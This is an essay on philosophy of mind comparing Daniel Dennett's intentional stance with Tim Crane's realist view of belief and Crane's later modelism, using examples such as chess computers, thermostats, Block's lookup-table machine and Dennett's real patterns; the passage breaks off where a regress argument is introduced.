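# Tim Crane's critique of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance

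## What Dennett says it is to have a belief

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it and built a theory of mind on it. He holds that anything others can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and that having beliefs consists in nothing more. The British philosopher Tim Crane, in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) and *Elements of Mind* (2001), holds instead that a belief is a real state of the thinker, with its own effects, whether or not anyone finds it useful for prediction.

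Crane and Dennett are both writing about intentionality, the mind's being about or directed on something. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending to act. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. Aboutness is an odd relation, since a person can want a two-ton diamond even if none has ever existed. It also depends on how the object is described. Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, although "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same man.

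Beliefs and desires are the usual examples of propositional attitudes, which are states whose content a "that" clause can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Yifeng, who doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years. Someone else might hope or fear the same thing.

Realists about belief think that people have beliefs whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. Instrumentalists regard talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction, which need not describe any real inner state. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts realism with interpretationism. For the realist, asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether they have caught a certain virus. The answer lies inside them, and an observer can only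 make a good guess at it. For the interpretationist, it is more like asking whether they have style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett thought we were mistaken to suppose that we must choose between realism and interpretationism.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the theory with a chess-playing computer and a human opponent who wants to know its next move.

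An opponent who knows a chess computer's program can work out its reply to any move by following the program's instructions. Dennett calls this the design stance. The opponent doesn't need to know what the machine is made of, and can make predictions at several levels of detail, from strategy generators down to transistors and switches. The opponent assumes that each part will do its job, so the prediction will be wrong if a part breaks down.

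From the physical stance, the opponent would start from the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits to the printed move. This prediction doesn't depend on what the machine is for, which is why people can predict a malfunction only from this stance. But the number of variables would overwhelm any person doing the calculation, so in practice people keep the physical stance for easy cases, such as a computer that isn't plugged in.

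Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance and ask what the best move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules, and the information it has about the position. Like the design stance, this assumes that the machine will work as designed, but it also assumes that the design is optimal, so the machine will "choose" the most rational move. The machine's information may include facts about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a weakness for knight-bishop exchanges.

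The intentional stance gives the chess machine's opponent a usable forecast when the other methods can't produce one in time. Even when the forecast doesn't identify a single move, it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. The stance is also riskier than the other methods. Its forecast can fail because the machine breaks down, the program has a weak spot, the opponent is wrong about what information the machine has, or the opponent plays worse chess than the machine and cannot find the best move. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware.

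Dennett calls anything that people can explain and predict in this third way an intentional system. He thinks it is a small step from saying that a machine has information and goals to saying that it has beliefs and desires. Possessing information in the relevant sense already requires more than storing it. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language they cannot read possesses the information in it, but only in a weak sense that is not enough to guide a chess move.

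Dennett warned that intentional predictions assume rationality and so cannot explain it, a point that bears on his later dispute with Crane. If a scientist describes a brain event as a "message" or a "command", something in the brain must understand it. Dennett calls this a loan of intelligence, because the scientist still has to find mechanisms that do the work without understanding anything. For the same reason, a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular hypothesis about how the system works inside.

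### The procedure and the thesis

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett turned the chess player's method into a general procedure. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have, on the same basis. Finally, we reason from those beliefs and desires to what the agent ought to do, and predict that it will do that. This reasoning yields a definite action in many cases, but not all.

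Dennett spells out what "ought" means here with further rules. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. This credits people with slightly too much, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. A false belief needs a special history, which Dennett thinks will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also has the true beliefs that he seems to see a snake and that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard from the stool. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system takes to be the best means to them. For rationality, the predictor starts with the ideal, on which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs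 and never contradict themselves, and revises downward as the case requires.

Nobody could credit a creature without language with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Speakers can have desires that specific, partly because ordering a meal forces them to say something more exact than they had in mind. Dennett suspects that this habit of putting things into words misleads philosophers into thinking of all beliefs as sentences stored in the head, when sentence-like beliefs are only a special case.

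Dennett holds that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by the intentional strategy. Likewise, someone believes a particular proposition if the interpretation that best predicts their behaviour includes that belief.

An obvious worry is that this makes everything a believer. Dennett's example is the lectern in the hall where he was speaking. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the strategy adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its supposed beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

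### The thermostat and the Martians

A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does respond to its surroundings. Dennett half-jokingly grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then takes most of them back because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, attached to different sensors and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, one can say it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F.

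Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that a place is probably cold if it is Winnipeg in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. Each addition gives its inner states a larger role in its reasoning and makes the device harder to move to another job without changing its organisation. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and Dennett is then ready to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Real belief does not begin at any single moment in this process. A thermostat and a person differ in degree, but the difference is so large that understanding the thermostat gives very little insight into how the person works.

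On Dennett's account, we interpret some of a thing's inner states as representations because the intentional strategy works. He does not first look for representations inside the thing and then credit it with beliefs.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with most of this but denies that thermostats have beliefs. He proposes a "unity condition": we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only where doing so groups together episodes that nothing simpler would group. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical explains every case and talk of belief adds nothing. An animal that gets its food by many different movements, set off by many different sensory inputs, can meet the condition. Bennett accepts that this too is a matter of degree, but some things still don't qualify at all.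 His amendment keeps the core of Dennett's account, on which belief is found in patterns of behaviour, but sets a stricter condition on the pattern.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more threatening objection. He imagined Martians who understand us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They can predict every human movement days in advance from the motions of particles, so they don't need to attribute beliefs to us. If we count as believers only for observers who can't do the physics, then our having beliefs looks like a fact about those observers rather than about us.

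Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone dial and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But unless they also see that countless other finger motions and vibrations would have had the same effect on the market, they miss a real pattern. All those different movements belong to the pattern because each is a way of ordering the shares.

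He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her side of a call in which her husband says he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same result only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking at an intersection that prevents a crash. To a Martian without the concept of belief, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who makes a bet with someone is already treating that person as having beliefs and desires. He thinks the flaw supports his view that beings who observe, predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional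 stance towards themselves.

The example shows that a complete physical forecast can leave out a regularity that matters. Dennett recognizes that what in the stockbroker's head produces the regularity is a separate question.

### The quarrel over "instrumentalism"

Many readers took Dennett for an instrumentalist, and his early wording gave them good reason. In 1971 he wrote that in defining intentional systems he was not claiming that they "really have beliefs and desires", only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A thing was an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He added that "the decision to adopt the strategy is pragmatic" and not intrinsically right or wrong.

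In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich calls Dennett a "self-professed instrumentalist" and supports this with quotations. Dennett had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, and as *abstracta*, things that exist only as part of a calculation, in contrast to *illata*, the posited entities of a scientific theory. In one of Dennett's own examples, the robot Ruth copies the inner processes of a woman called Mary, while the robot Sally produces the same actions by quite different computations. From the intentional stance all three have the same beliefs, so ascribing those beliefs does not specify what goes on inside any of them.

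Stich objects that ordinary people do not think of beliefs this way. They take a belief to be a state that can cause a person to act, and they do not expect believers to be ideally rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, the customer first thinks that he is not yet good at sums, which is a coherent description of a believer who reasons badly. This objection is stronger against a theory that ties belief to ideal rationality than against one that lets the predictor assume less rationality, as Dennett sometimes does. Dennett also conceded that we would no longer think of certain "people" as believers and moral agents if we discovered that they were puppets under remote control from Mars, and Stich uses this concession against him. The puppets would be as predictable as before, so on Dennett's official theory they should still have beliefs.

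Stich complains that Dennett's instrumentalism is hard to criticize because "the target refuses to stay still", and *True Believers* supports his complaint. There Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one observers can discern only by adopting the predictive strategy. He admits that his earlier presentation sometimes suggested that a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, and he rejects that view. Although people are free to adopt the stance or not, whether it would succeed is not up to them.

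Dennett calls his view a milder sort of realism. It differs from strong realism over cases where a person is deceiving himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs. Two rival interpretations may then predict his behavior about equally well. A strong realist would insist that he still has some definite set of beliefs that the intentional strategy cannot identify. Dennett says that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes, and that this is itself an objective fact about him.

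The old label "instrumentalism" stuck regardless, and Lycan (1988) still used it seven years later in the title *Dennett's instrumentalism*. Bennett blames the word "stance", which he thinks makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Dennett's view "soft instrumentalism", mainly because of his later paper "Real Patterns" (1991). On this view, beliefs are real in the way that the equator is real. No line runs across the ground, but we can use the equator to describe accurately where countries lie.

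Stich and Dennett disagree about what brain science could show. Stich holds that if the brain lacks the kind of organisation that everyday talk of beliefs assumes, then there are no beliefs. Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour that the Martians missed, whose existence he thinks is beyond serious doubt, from a possible matching pattern inside the head. In this second pattern, each belief would have its own inner state, built from parts roughly as a sentence is built from words. Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, but he regarded it as an empirical hypothesis and thought that people would have beliefs even if it were false.

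## Why Crane's two books treat beliefs as real causes

Crane argues with Dennett less in his two books than the contrast between their views would suggest. *Consciousness and the Mechanical Mind*, the closing chapter of the second edition of *The Mechanical Mind* (Crane 2003), mentions Dennett at three points, all about consciousness. It cites him as a philosopher who denies that experiences have "qualia", meaning felt qualities that represent nothing, as a critic of a thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about wine but has never tasted any, and as the author of a book that Crane recommends. *Summary of Elements of Mind* does not mention Dennett. Crane later told Richard Marshall in an interview that he had "rather neglected" Dennett's work when writing *The Mechanical Mind*. Most of the case for beliefs as causes therefore bears on the intentional stance only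 by implication.

### From explaining people to inner causes

In *The Mechanical World Picture*, which opens the book's third edition, Crane uses "mechanical" for any system of causes that works according to natural laws or regularities, deterministic or not. A mechanical explanation of the mind has to place it among causes and effects and state the regularities that hold within it. It doesn't have to turn psychology into physics, and Crane strongly doubts that the other sciences reduce to physics.

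In chapter 2, Crane argues for this view starting from everyday remarks about other people, and he calls the argument fairly standard. It goes as follows, using an ordinary example.

1. We explain what people do by conjecturing what they think and want. A man looks out at dark clouds, goes to the cupboard and leaves the house with an umbrella. His neighbour supposes that he expects rain and wants to stay dry.
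2. The behaviour doesn't settle which thoughts he has. He may be returning the umbrella to a friend. His thoughts are therefore something other than the behaviour, and lie behind it.
3. Explanations of this kind cite causes. The man may expect rain and also want to return the umbrella, although only one of these moved him. "He took it because he expected rain" is true only if that expectation helped to produce the action.
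4. So thoughts are inner states that produce behaviour, or as Crane puts it, "the springs of action".

The argument about the man's two reasons goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Dennett could accept everything before it, since the intentional strategy is itself a method for making such conjectures. But if the neighbour only wants to know whether the man will leave with an umbrella, both reasons lead to the same prediction, which comes true whichever reason moved him. A causal realist thinks there is a further fact about which reason caused the action, and the successful prediction doesn't show which one did.

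Dennett can reply that the two reasons lead to different predictions in other circumstances. If the friend telephones to say that he has bought a new umbrella, a man who was only running an errand leaves the old one in the cupboard, while a man worried about rain takes it anyway. A predictor who considers enough cases like this can tell the two men apart. The realist will answer that the men already differ on a day when nobody telephones, and that this difference explains why their behaviour would diverge. That seems right as an account of what "because" means in everyday explanations, but it shows less about what is in the head. Although something about the man made the difference, it doesn't follow that each of his beliefs is a separate part of him.

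The causal picture also makes sense of the puppets Stich used against Dennett. Their movements are caused from Mars, not by any thoughts of their own, which would explain why people stop calling them believers.

### Representation as a starting point

Dennett starts from the success of the intentional strategy, while Crane is prepared to start with representation and leave it undefined. In an encyclopedia entry, *Intentionality as the Mark of the Mental* (1998), he describes three philosophical attitudes to the mind's aboutness. Some philosophers deny that it is real and some accept it as primitive, but most analytic philosophers of the late twentieth century hoped to explain it in other terms. Their usual model was natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. On this model, a brain state would be about whatever regularly causes it.

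The main difficulty for this proposal is explaining error. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about horses-or-cows, and the person who takes the cow for a horse has made no mistake. In *Consciousness and the Mechanical Mind*, Crane concludes that attempts to explain representation in non-mental terms failed because of problems with misrepresentation and complexity, and that representation may have to be a basic concept in the theory of mind. Correctness and incorrectness would then be basic too, because anything that represents can do so correctly or incorrectly. He thinks this is compatible with the causal picture, since the mechanisms underlying representation can be causal even if nobody can define representation in causal terms. He was blunter with Marshall, calling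 the project of defining content in non-intentional terms "a failure" and saying that a naturalist should take mental representation as a natural fact.

Dennett could complain that Crane assumes intelligence without saying when it will be explained. Crane can answer that scientists can investigate how brains represent without first defining representation. One drawback of his position is that a theory that takes representation as basic provides no test of its own for deciding whether a thermostat or a sea creature has beliefs, whereas Dennett's account does.

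### Object, mode and content

In *Elements of Mind*, Crane holds that every mental state is directed on something, and he analyses this directedness using three ideas.

When a child dreads Father Christmas, the intentional object of her state is Father Christmas, because he is what the state is directed on. An intentional object need not be a thing of any kind, because some intentional objects don't exist. The intentional mode is the way she is directed on the object, here dread. Her brother may look forward to Father Christmas, which is a different mode with the same object. The intentional content is the object as it appears to her, or in Crane's terms the object under a certain aspect. If she dreads Father Christmas as a stranger who enters the house at night, and her cousin dreads him as the judge of who has behaved well, their states have the same object and mode but different contents.

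Because of the difference in content, one girl bolts her bedroom door and the other tidies her room. Father Christmas doesn't exist, so he can't cause either action. Crane concludes that intentional states are generally not relations to their objects, since a relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. It is then natural to look for the cause in the girl's own state. In Crane's view, not all such states are propositional attitudes, because one can love or hate a person without loving or hating that something is the case.

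Crane denies that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. One reason is that people can think about things that don't exist. Another is that he finds it coherent, though false, to suppose that someone is a brain in a vat, kept alive and fed signals that make everything seem normal. Most of that person's beliefs about their surroundings would be false. Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs fit this case badly, because they treat false beliefs as exceptions among mostly true ones. Crane doesn't draw this contrast himself, but it follows from the two accounts.

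An aspect is a way that something appears to someone, so aspects also involve a perspective. In *Elements of Mind*, a creature with a mind is one that has a perspective on the world. Crane told Marshall that a subject's point of view is part of reality and that psychologists can study it. He agreed with Dennett that there is no "Cartesian Theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together, but thought that believing in a point of view doesn't require believing in such a place.

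Dennett's account of belief also involves a point of view, but it is the predictor's. This raises the question of whether a creature could be fully predictable and have no perspective of its own. The "zombie" of recent philosophy is such a creature, a physical replica of a person that behaves the same way but isn't conscious. It would pass Dennett's test for belief, and Crane finds no incoherence in the idea of one. But he adds that we can perhaps allow the zombie all sorts of unconscious mental states. If these include beliefs, the zombie shows only that Dennett's test doesn't detect consciousness, not that it fails as a test for belief.

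### Do thoughts have effects because of what they are about?

A belief could be a cause without its content making any difference. If a dictionary falls off a shelf and breaks a glass, its weight explains the damage and its words are irrelevant. Crane (1992) discusses the worry that all mental causes are like this and produce movements through their physical properties alone. In that case, he writes, our thoughts and sensations "never literally make things happen".

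The worry comes from physics. Many philosophers accept that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If a brain event is enough to raise someone's arm, the desire to raise it seems unnecessary as a cause. Physicalists have traditionally replied that the desire is the brain event. Many of them have since given up that identity, and Crane gives it up too. In *Elements of Mind* he defends "emergentism", on which mental properties are new features of reality "with their own causal powers". These properties depend on the brain by laws of nature. A brain without a mind would break those laws but would not be strictly impossible, so Crane can accept that zombies are possible. He also considers rejecting one version of the principle that physical causes are always sufficient.

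Crane himself calls emergentism "undeniably controversial", but a realist about belief doesn't need it. In *The Mechanical Mind* he requires only that the mind be a causal mechanism that affects behaviour, and he leaves open whether that mechanism is physical. *Elements of Mind* makes a stronger claim, which Dennett would find harder to accept.

### Beliefs as unconscious states

Crane is a realist about beliefs, but he denies that they are ever conscious. He made this claim in *Elements of Mind* and developed it in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, which starts from the difference between a state and an event. A belief is a state that a person keeps while asleep or thinking of something else, whereas consciousness is made up of events, such as pains and passing thoughts. Someone may believe for years that Mongolia had the second largest empire in history. When the subject comes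 up, they have a thought with that content and become conscious of what they believe, but the belief itself was there before the thought and remains afterwards. Crane compares having a belief to having access to money in a bank account, which doesn't require withdrawing any.

In *Conscious Belief*, Pitt (2016) rejects the premise that a sleeping person literally has beliefs. He thinks saying that she does is like saying that a silent woman sings well, which describes how she sings when she does sing. If Pitt is right, belief could be conscious after all, and only a readiness for it would last through sleep. But when people say that a sleeping doctor believes in vaccination, they do seem to mean that she believes in it now, much as they mean that she owns a house now.

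If beliefs are never conscious, as Crane holds, introspection can't show that they are real. The evidence has to come from their effects on behaviour and on the thoughts that occur to people. Dennett also starts from what believers do, but he takes belief to be the pattern in those effects, while Crane takes it to be a state that produces them.

### Realism without sentences in the brain

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis goes further than the claim that beliefs are inner causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes it as the proposal that thinking takes place in a mental language, often called Mentalese. On this view, Mentalese has words for whales and mammals, which combine into a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. To believe that whales are mammals is to stand in the right psychological relation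 to that sentence. One argument for the hypothesis is that anyone who can think that Anthony loves Cleopatra can also think that Cleopatra loves Anthony, as one would expect if both thoughts were built from the same words.

Dennett's best-known counterexample came from a conversation with a designer of chess programs, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing written in the program meant "get the queen out early", and the tendency came from other rules working together. This might happen in a program that scores a position by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares, a rook 14 and a knight 8, so such a program will often gain most by moving its queen, even without a rule to bring it out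 early.

The example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that each belief must have its own sentence, but much less of a problem for causal realism. The scoring rule is a real feature of the machine and produces the early queen moves, so the attitude has a cause inside the program even though no single line expresses it. The realist does have to stop expecting every belief to be a separate item in the head.

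Crane's own history shows that one can be a realist about mental states without believing in a language of thought. He told Marshall that *The Mechanical Mind* was a defence of many of Fodor's ideas, but that he now found the language of thought "very speculative". In *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, Crane (2015) goes further and sees no reason to believe that there is such a language, but he still affirms a "robust psychological realism".

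### A machine that looks up its answers

The American philosopher Ned Block devised a direct test of whether predictable behaviour is enough. He first aimed it at Alan Turing's proposal that a machine is intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block also points out that Turing never specified who the judge should be. An expert on intelligent machines might recognise one that would fool everyone else.

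In this thought experiment, the conversation lasts an hour, and programmers have written down and stored every sensible conversation that would fit. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. It can discuss the milk in the fridge as sensibly as anyone. But the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. No state of the machine has the function of tracking the milk, and nothing in it draws a conclusion.

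The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn and takes thirty turns, the table must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore do something cleverer than look up answers.

This is a good defence of predictability as evidence, but it doesn't rescue Dennett's thesis. The thesis is about what belief is, so a merely possible counterexample counts against it. Dennett could reply that he is interested only in things that could exist. But that reply works because real things need a certain kind of internal organisation to behave so well, and a realist would say that this organisation is what makes them believers.

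### Are real patterns causes?

Dennett answers realists most fully in his paper "Real Patterns" (1991). He argues that a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing.

A string of 100 digits, each 0 or 1, takes 100 bits to list. Suppose the digits alternate, 0101 and so on, except in two places. A shorter description states the rule and gives the positions of the exceptions. Seven bits are enough to pick out any position in the string, because 2⁷ is 128. If stating the rule takes 20 bits, the whole description takes 20 + (2 × 7) = 34 bits. With ten exceptions it takes 90 bits, which is still shorter than listing the digits. With twelve it takes 104 bits, which is longer.

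Belief works like the rule in this example. "She thinks there is no milk and wants some" summarizes many possible movements in a few words, and her lapses are the exceptions. How much this shortens the description doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so Dennett has a good answer to the charge that beliefs are useful fictions.

However, the length of a description doesn't show what produced the data. Either a faulty clock or a clerk could have printed those 100 digits. Similarly, the conversation Block's machine has about the fridge would be just as easy to sum up in terms of what the machine thinks and wants, even though a table produces every line.

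Dennett can still argue that patterns have some causal role. His main example in the paper is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps. People who know the game say that a glider struck another shape and destroyed it, and they predict the result without calculating each cell. If that is enough to make a glider a cause, beliefs understood as patterns can be causes too, and Dennett can meet much of the demand in *The Mechanical Mind*. But the glider has no powers beyond those of its cells, so the comparison can't account for the new causal powers that Crane claims in *Elements of Mind*. It also doesn't help with Block's machine, where the pattern is in the conversation and no corresponding state inside the machine produces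 it.

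## How Crane later moved closer to Dennett

In his two books, Crane asked what beliefs are and what they cause. He later asked what people are doing when they say that someone believes something, which is the question Dennett had started from. Crane presented an early version of *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains* (2015) at a 2012 workshop on one of Dennett's distinctions, and Dennett commented on it.

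### Propositions as models

The paper starts with the brain. In one picture of a domino, some of the spots look like hollows and others like bumps, and they swap if someone turns the picture upside down. The neuroscientist Chris Frith explains this by saying that the brain uses the rule that light usually comes from above, so a hollow is dark at the top and a bump is dark at the bottom.

Crane thinks such an explanation can make sense even if the rule isn't written anywhere in the brain. The scientist pairs brain states with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as that light comes from above. The pairing is useful if the brain passes from one state to the next much as a person would reason from the rule and the shading to a conclusion about the shape. But it may not always be useful. In a well-known illusion, people see a white triangle over three black discs, and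 they still see it after learning that nobody drew one. Someone who had inferred that there was a triangle would have changed their mind, which is a reason not to describe this process as an inference.

Crane then applies the same account to the beliefs of a whole person. A model, in his sense, is a simplified stand-in that scientists use to understand a more complex real system. Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom to the solar system, which physicists already understood, to help them think about the atom. Crane holds that we use propositions in this way. We know that if Scotland should be an independent country, then some countries should be independent. So when we say that a voter believes the first claim, we expect her to believe the second. If she doesn't, we revise the model. Crane treats this assumption of rationality, which Dennett's predictor also makes, as the ordinary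 idealisation found in any model.

Fodor and others had held that believing is a real relation between a person and a proposition, and that a theory of the mind must explain this relation. Crane treats the relation as part of how we describe the person. Similarly, a thermometer relates a room to the number 20, but nobody needs a theory of how the room and the number are connected.

This also lets Crane avoid a long dispute about what propositions are. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Every truth of arithmetic is true in all possible situations, so on this view a child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes every other truth of arithmetic. Crane concludes only that these sets make a good model of belief for some purposes and a bad one for others.

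### The dog and the tree

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog that chases a cat and believes the cat went up a certain tree. The belief seems obvious from what the dog does. But people who think of something as a tree usually also think that it is alive and grew, and the dog presumably thinks neither. If a belief is a definite state with a definite content, there should be an exact answer to what the dog believes, but no English sentence seems to give it.

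Crane replies that the dog has a point of view, and that "the cat went up the tree" picks out one feature of it. The description is true, because the thing the dog is thinking about is a tree, but partial, because the dog doesn't think of trees as we do. A scientist who wanted to know which features of the tree the dog responds to might use a different description.

The same is true of people. Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, imagines three people on Westminster Bridge who all believe that the building in front of them is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution, Bert uses "British" to mean "English", and Carol doesn't distinguish parliament from government. They would draw different conclusions from what they believe, so no single sentence captures everything each of them thinks about the building, but saying that they believe it is the British Parliament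 still picks out something they share.

In the 2015 paper, Crane denies that this makes belief "simply" a matter of interpretation. He says there is a fact about what a person believes, though it is often very complex because each belief depends on so many others. He acknowledges that his view "owes a lot" to Dennett, but he rejects the label of instrumentalism and calls the view "a robust psychological realism". Scientists can use models of the atom and still be realists about atoms, and he thinks the same is true of the mind.

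The comparison supports less than Crane's wording suggests. A physicist can be a realist about atoms while denying that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Being a realist about the thing modelled doesn't require believing that each item in the model is real. So on this analogy, a person's outlook can be real, but whether it contains separate beliefs remains open.

### From many beliefs to one Worldview

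Crane took up that question two years later by asking how many beliefs a person has. If beliefs are distinct states, each with its own content, it should be possible in principle to count them, like the hairs on someone's head. But an answer such as 1,758,876 seems absurd. People can also produce new examples at will. Anyone who considers it will agree that some houses are bigger than others, for instance, but it is hard to say whether this was already one of their beliefs.

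Crane suggests that we give up the list. He proposes that a person has a single unconscious "worldview", a complex structure of dispositions through which they represent the world, and that each ascription of a belief models some aspect of it. He borrows from Dennett the case of Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may sincerely admire them, or he may be pretending out of love. Crane adds that when Sam is asked to nominate artists for a major prize in complete secrecy, he leaves his son out. Perhaps he never thought the paintings were good, or perhaps he does but is too scrupulous to favour his family. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes the paintings are good, because his dispositions conflict.

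At this stage the worldview was a store of beliefs only. Crane then wrote two papers with the philosopher Katalin Farkas in which the Worldview, now capitalised, also includes desires and emotions. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) discusses Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that the races are equally intelligent but acts in ways that suggest otherwise. She may believe what she says but like white students more, and this preference may affect her judgement. Or she may keep her preferences out of her judgements but be in two minds about whether the races are equally intelligent. Crane and Farkas think there may be nothing in Juliet that settles which description is correct. If so, even sorting her dispositions into beliefs and preferences is part of the modelling.

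They compare the unconscious to a swamp, where pulling something out may break it or disturb what lies around it. So there may be no sharp difference between finding out what one thinks and making up one's mind.

### Does Maja want to emigrate?

The main example in the other paper is Maja, a doctor in a country whose politics and health service are getting worse. Her friends Sofia and Ali are about to move abroad and wonder whether she would like to go too. Ali thinks Maja wants to stay, although she is dissatisfied with much of her life there. Sofia thinks Maja wants to leave but is paralysed by anxiety about starting again.

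In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, Crane and Farkas hold that Ali and Sofia have competing models of Maja's Worldview, both simplified and both of some use in predicting her. A straightforward realist would say instead that either Ali or Sofia is wrong. Suppose Maja reads an advertisement for a hospital job abroad and lets the deadline pass. Ali's model gives the simpler explanation of why she missed the deadline, and Sofia's of why she read the advertisement. More evidence may show that one model is better, but it need not show that only one is right.

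When her friends ask Maja herself, she has to think. She remembers feeling slightly envious at their news. She has also been looking at job offers abroad, and had put this down to curiosity. She concludes that she wants to live in another country. In doing so she gives some considerations more weight and others less, and afterwards she remembers having reached the conclusion. Her Worldview has changed slightly since she began. She can still be wrong, for instance if she was merely too impressed by Sofia's choices.

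One might object that Maja was already disposed to reach this conclusion, so the desire must have been there all along. Crane and Farkas reply that people are free to emphasise some things and play down others, so their dispositions don't determine the result. That reply relies on a disputed view of free will, and they don't seem to need it. A disposition to form a desire on reflection isn't the desire itself, just as someone who is certain to learn French if she moves to Paris doesn't speak French yet.

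Simpler beliefs can also fail to fit a person's dispositions. A hotel guest moves from the first floor to the seventh on the third day of his stay. When he gets into the lift, he automatically presses the button for the first. He hasn't forgotten the move, and he firmly believes that his room is on the seventh floor, but someone who fully matched the profile of that belief would press 7. Crane and Farkas think we could either say that nobody's state perfectly fits the profile of any belief, or loosen the profile to allow for old habits, in which case some beliefs exist. They think belief ascriptions are useful either way.

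They conclude that consciousness and the Worldview are real but that many of the beliefs and desires we usefully ascribe are not. In the same way, an astronomer may treat a real planet as if its mass were evenly spread, although the evenly dense object in the model doesn't exist. This makes them "minimal fictionalists" about standing states, their term for unconscious states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. They hold that many ordinary claims about these states are literally false but that we should keep making them because they are useful.

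They prefer to call the view "modelism", because a novelist can depart from the truth to improve the story, while people who make models depart from it only because reality is too complicated or they know too little about it. If Maja adjusted her motives to make her life more interesting to describe, she would be deceiving herself.

### Consciousness and the regress argument

Crane and Farkas agree with Dennett that we use the concept of belief mainly to interpret people, but they apply this account only to standing states. They exclude conscious episodes, such as a headache or a person's thought that she wants to leave, because people are directly aware of these. They think nobody would first get the idea of feelings by theorising about other people. Dennett, by contrast, treats consciousness the same way as belief. According to Crane, he held in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that a kind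 of interpretation determines even the content of conscious states.

They also distinguish themselves from Dennett by stressing that self-interpretation changes what it describes. But they are closer to him here than they suggest, because *True Believers* says that people who have put a desire into words acquire an interest in satisfying exactly that desire. For example, someone who orders a two-egg omelette now wants two eggs.

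Crane and Farkas give a further reason for leaving consciousness out, an argument that Crane had already sketched in 2017. It runs as follows.

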